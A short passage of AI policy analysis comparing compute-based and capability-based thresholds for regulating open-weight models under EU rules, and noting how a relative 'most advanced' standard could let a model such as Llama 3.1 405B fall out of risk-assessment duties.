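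Tse and colleagues would instead base requirements on capability, with the strictest for models that surpass the best closed ones. Capability is a better guide to danger, but a developer learns how capable its model is only after training and testing it, and a careless test can make the model look weaker than it is. Compute is easy to calculate and known in advance. Under EU rules, a developer that plans to pass 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission before training ends. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must run thorough tests, as long as the test results decide whether they may publish.

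The Commission calls compute an imperfect measure and says it may use benchmarks in future. Its legal test for systemic risk is already based on capability, but it compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, so the standard rises as those models improve. By 2027, Meta could fairly argue that Llama 3.1 405B is no longer among the most advanced models. If the Commission agreed, Meta would no longer have to assess the model's risks, even though the weights would be as capable as they were in 2024.
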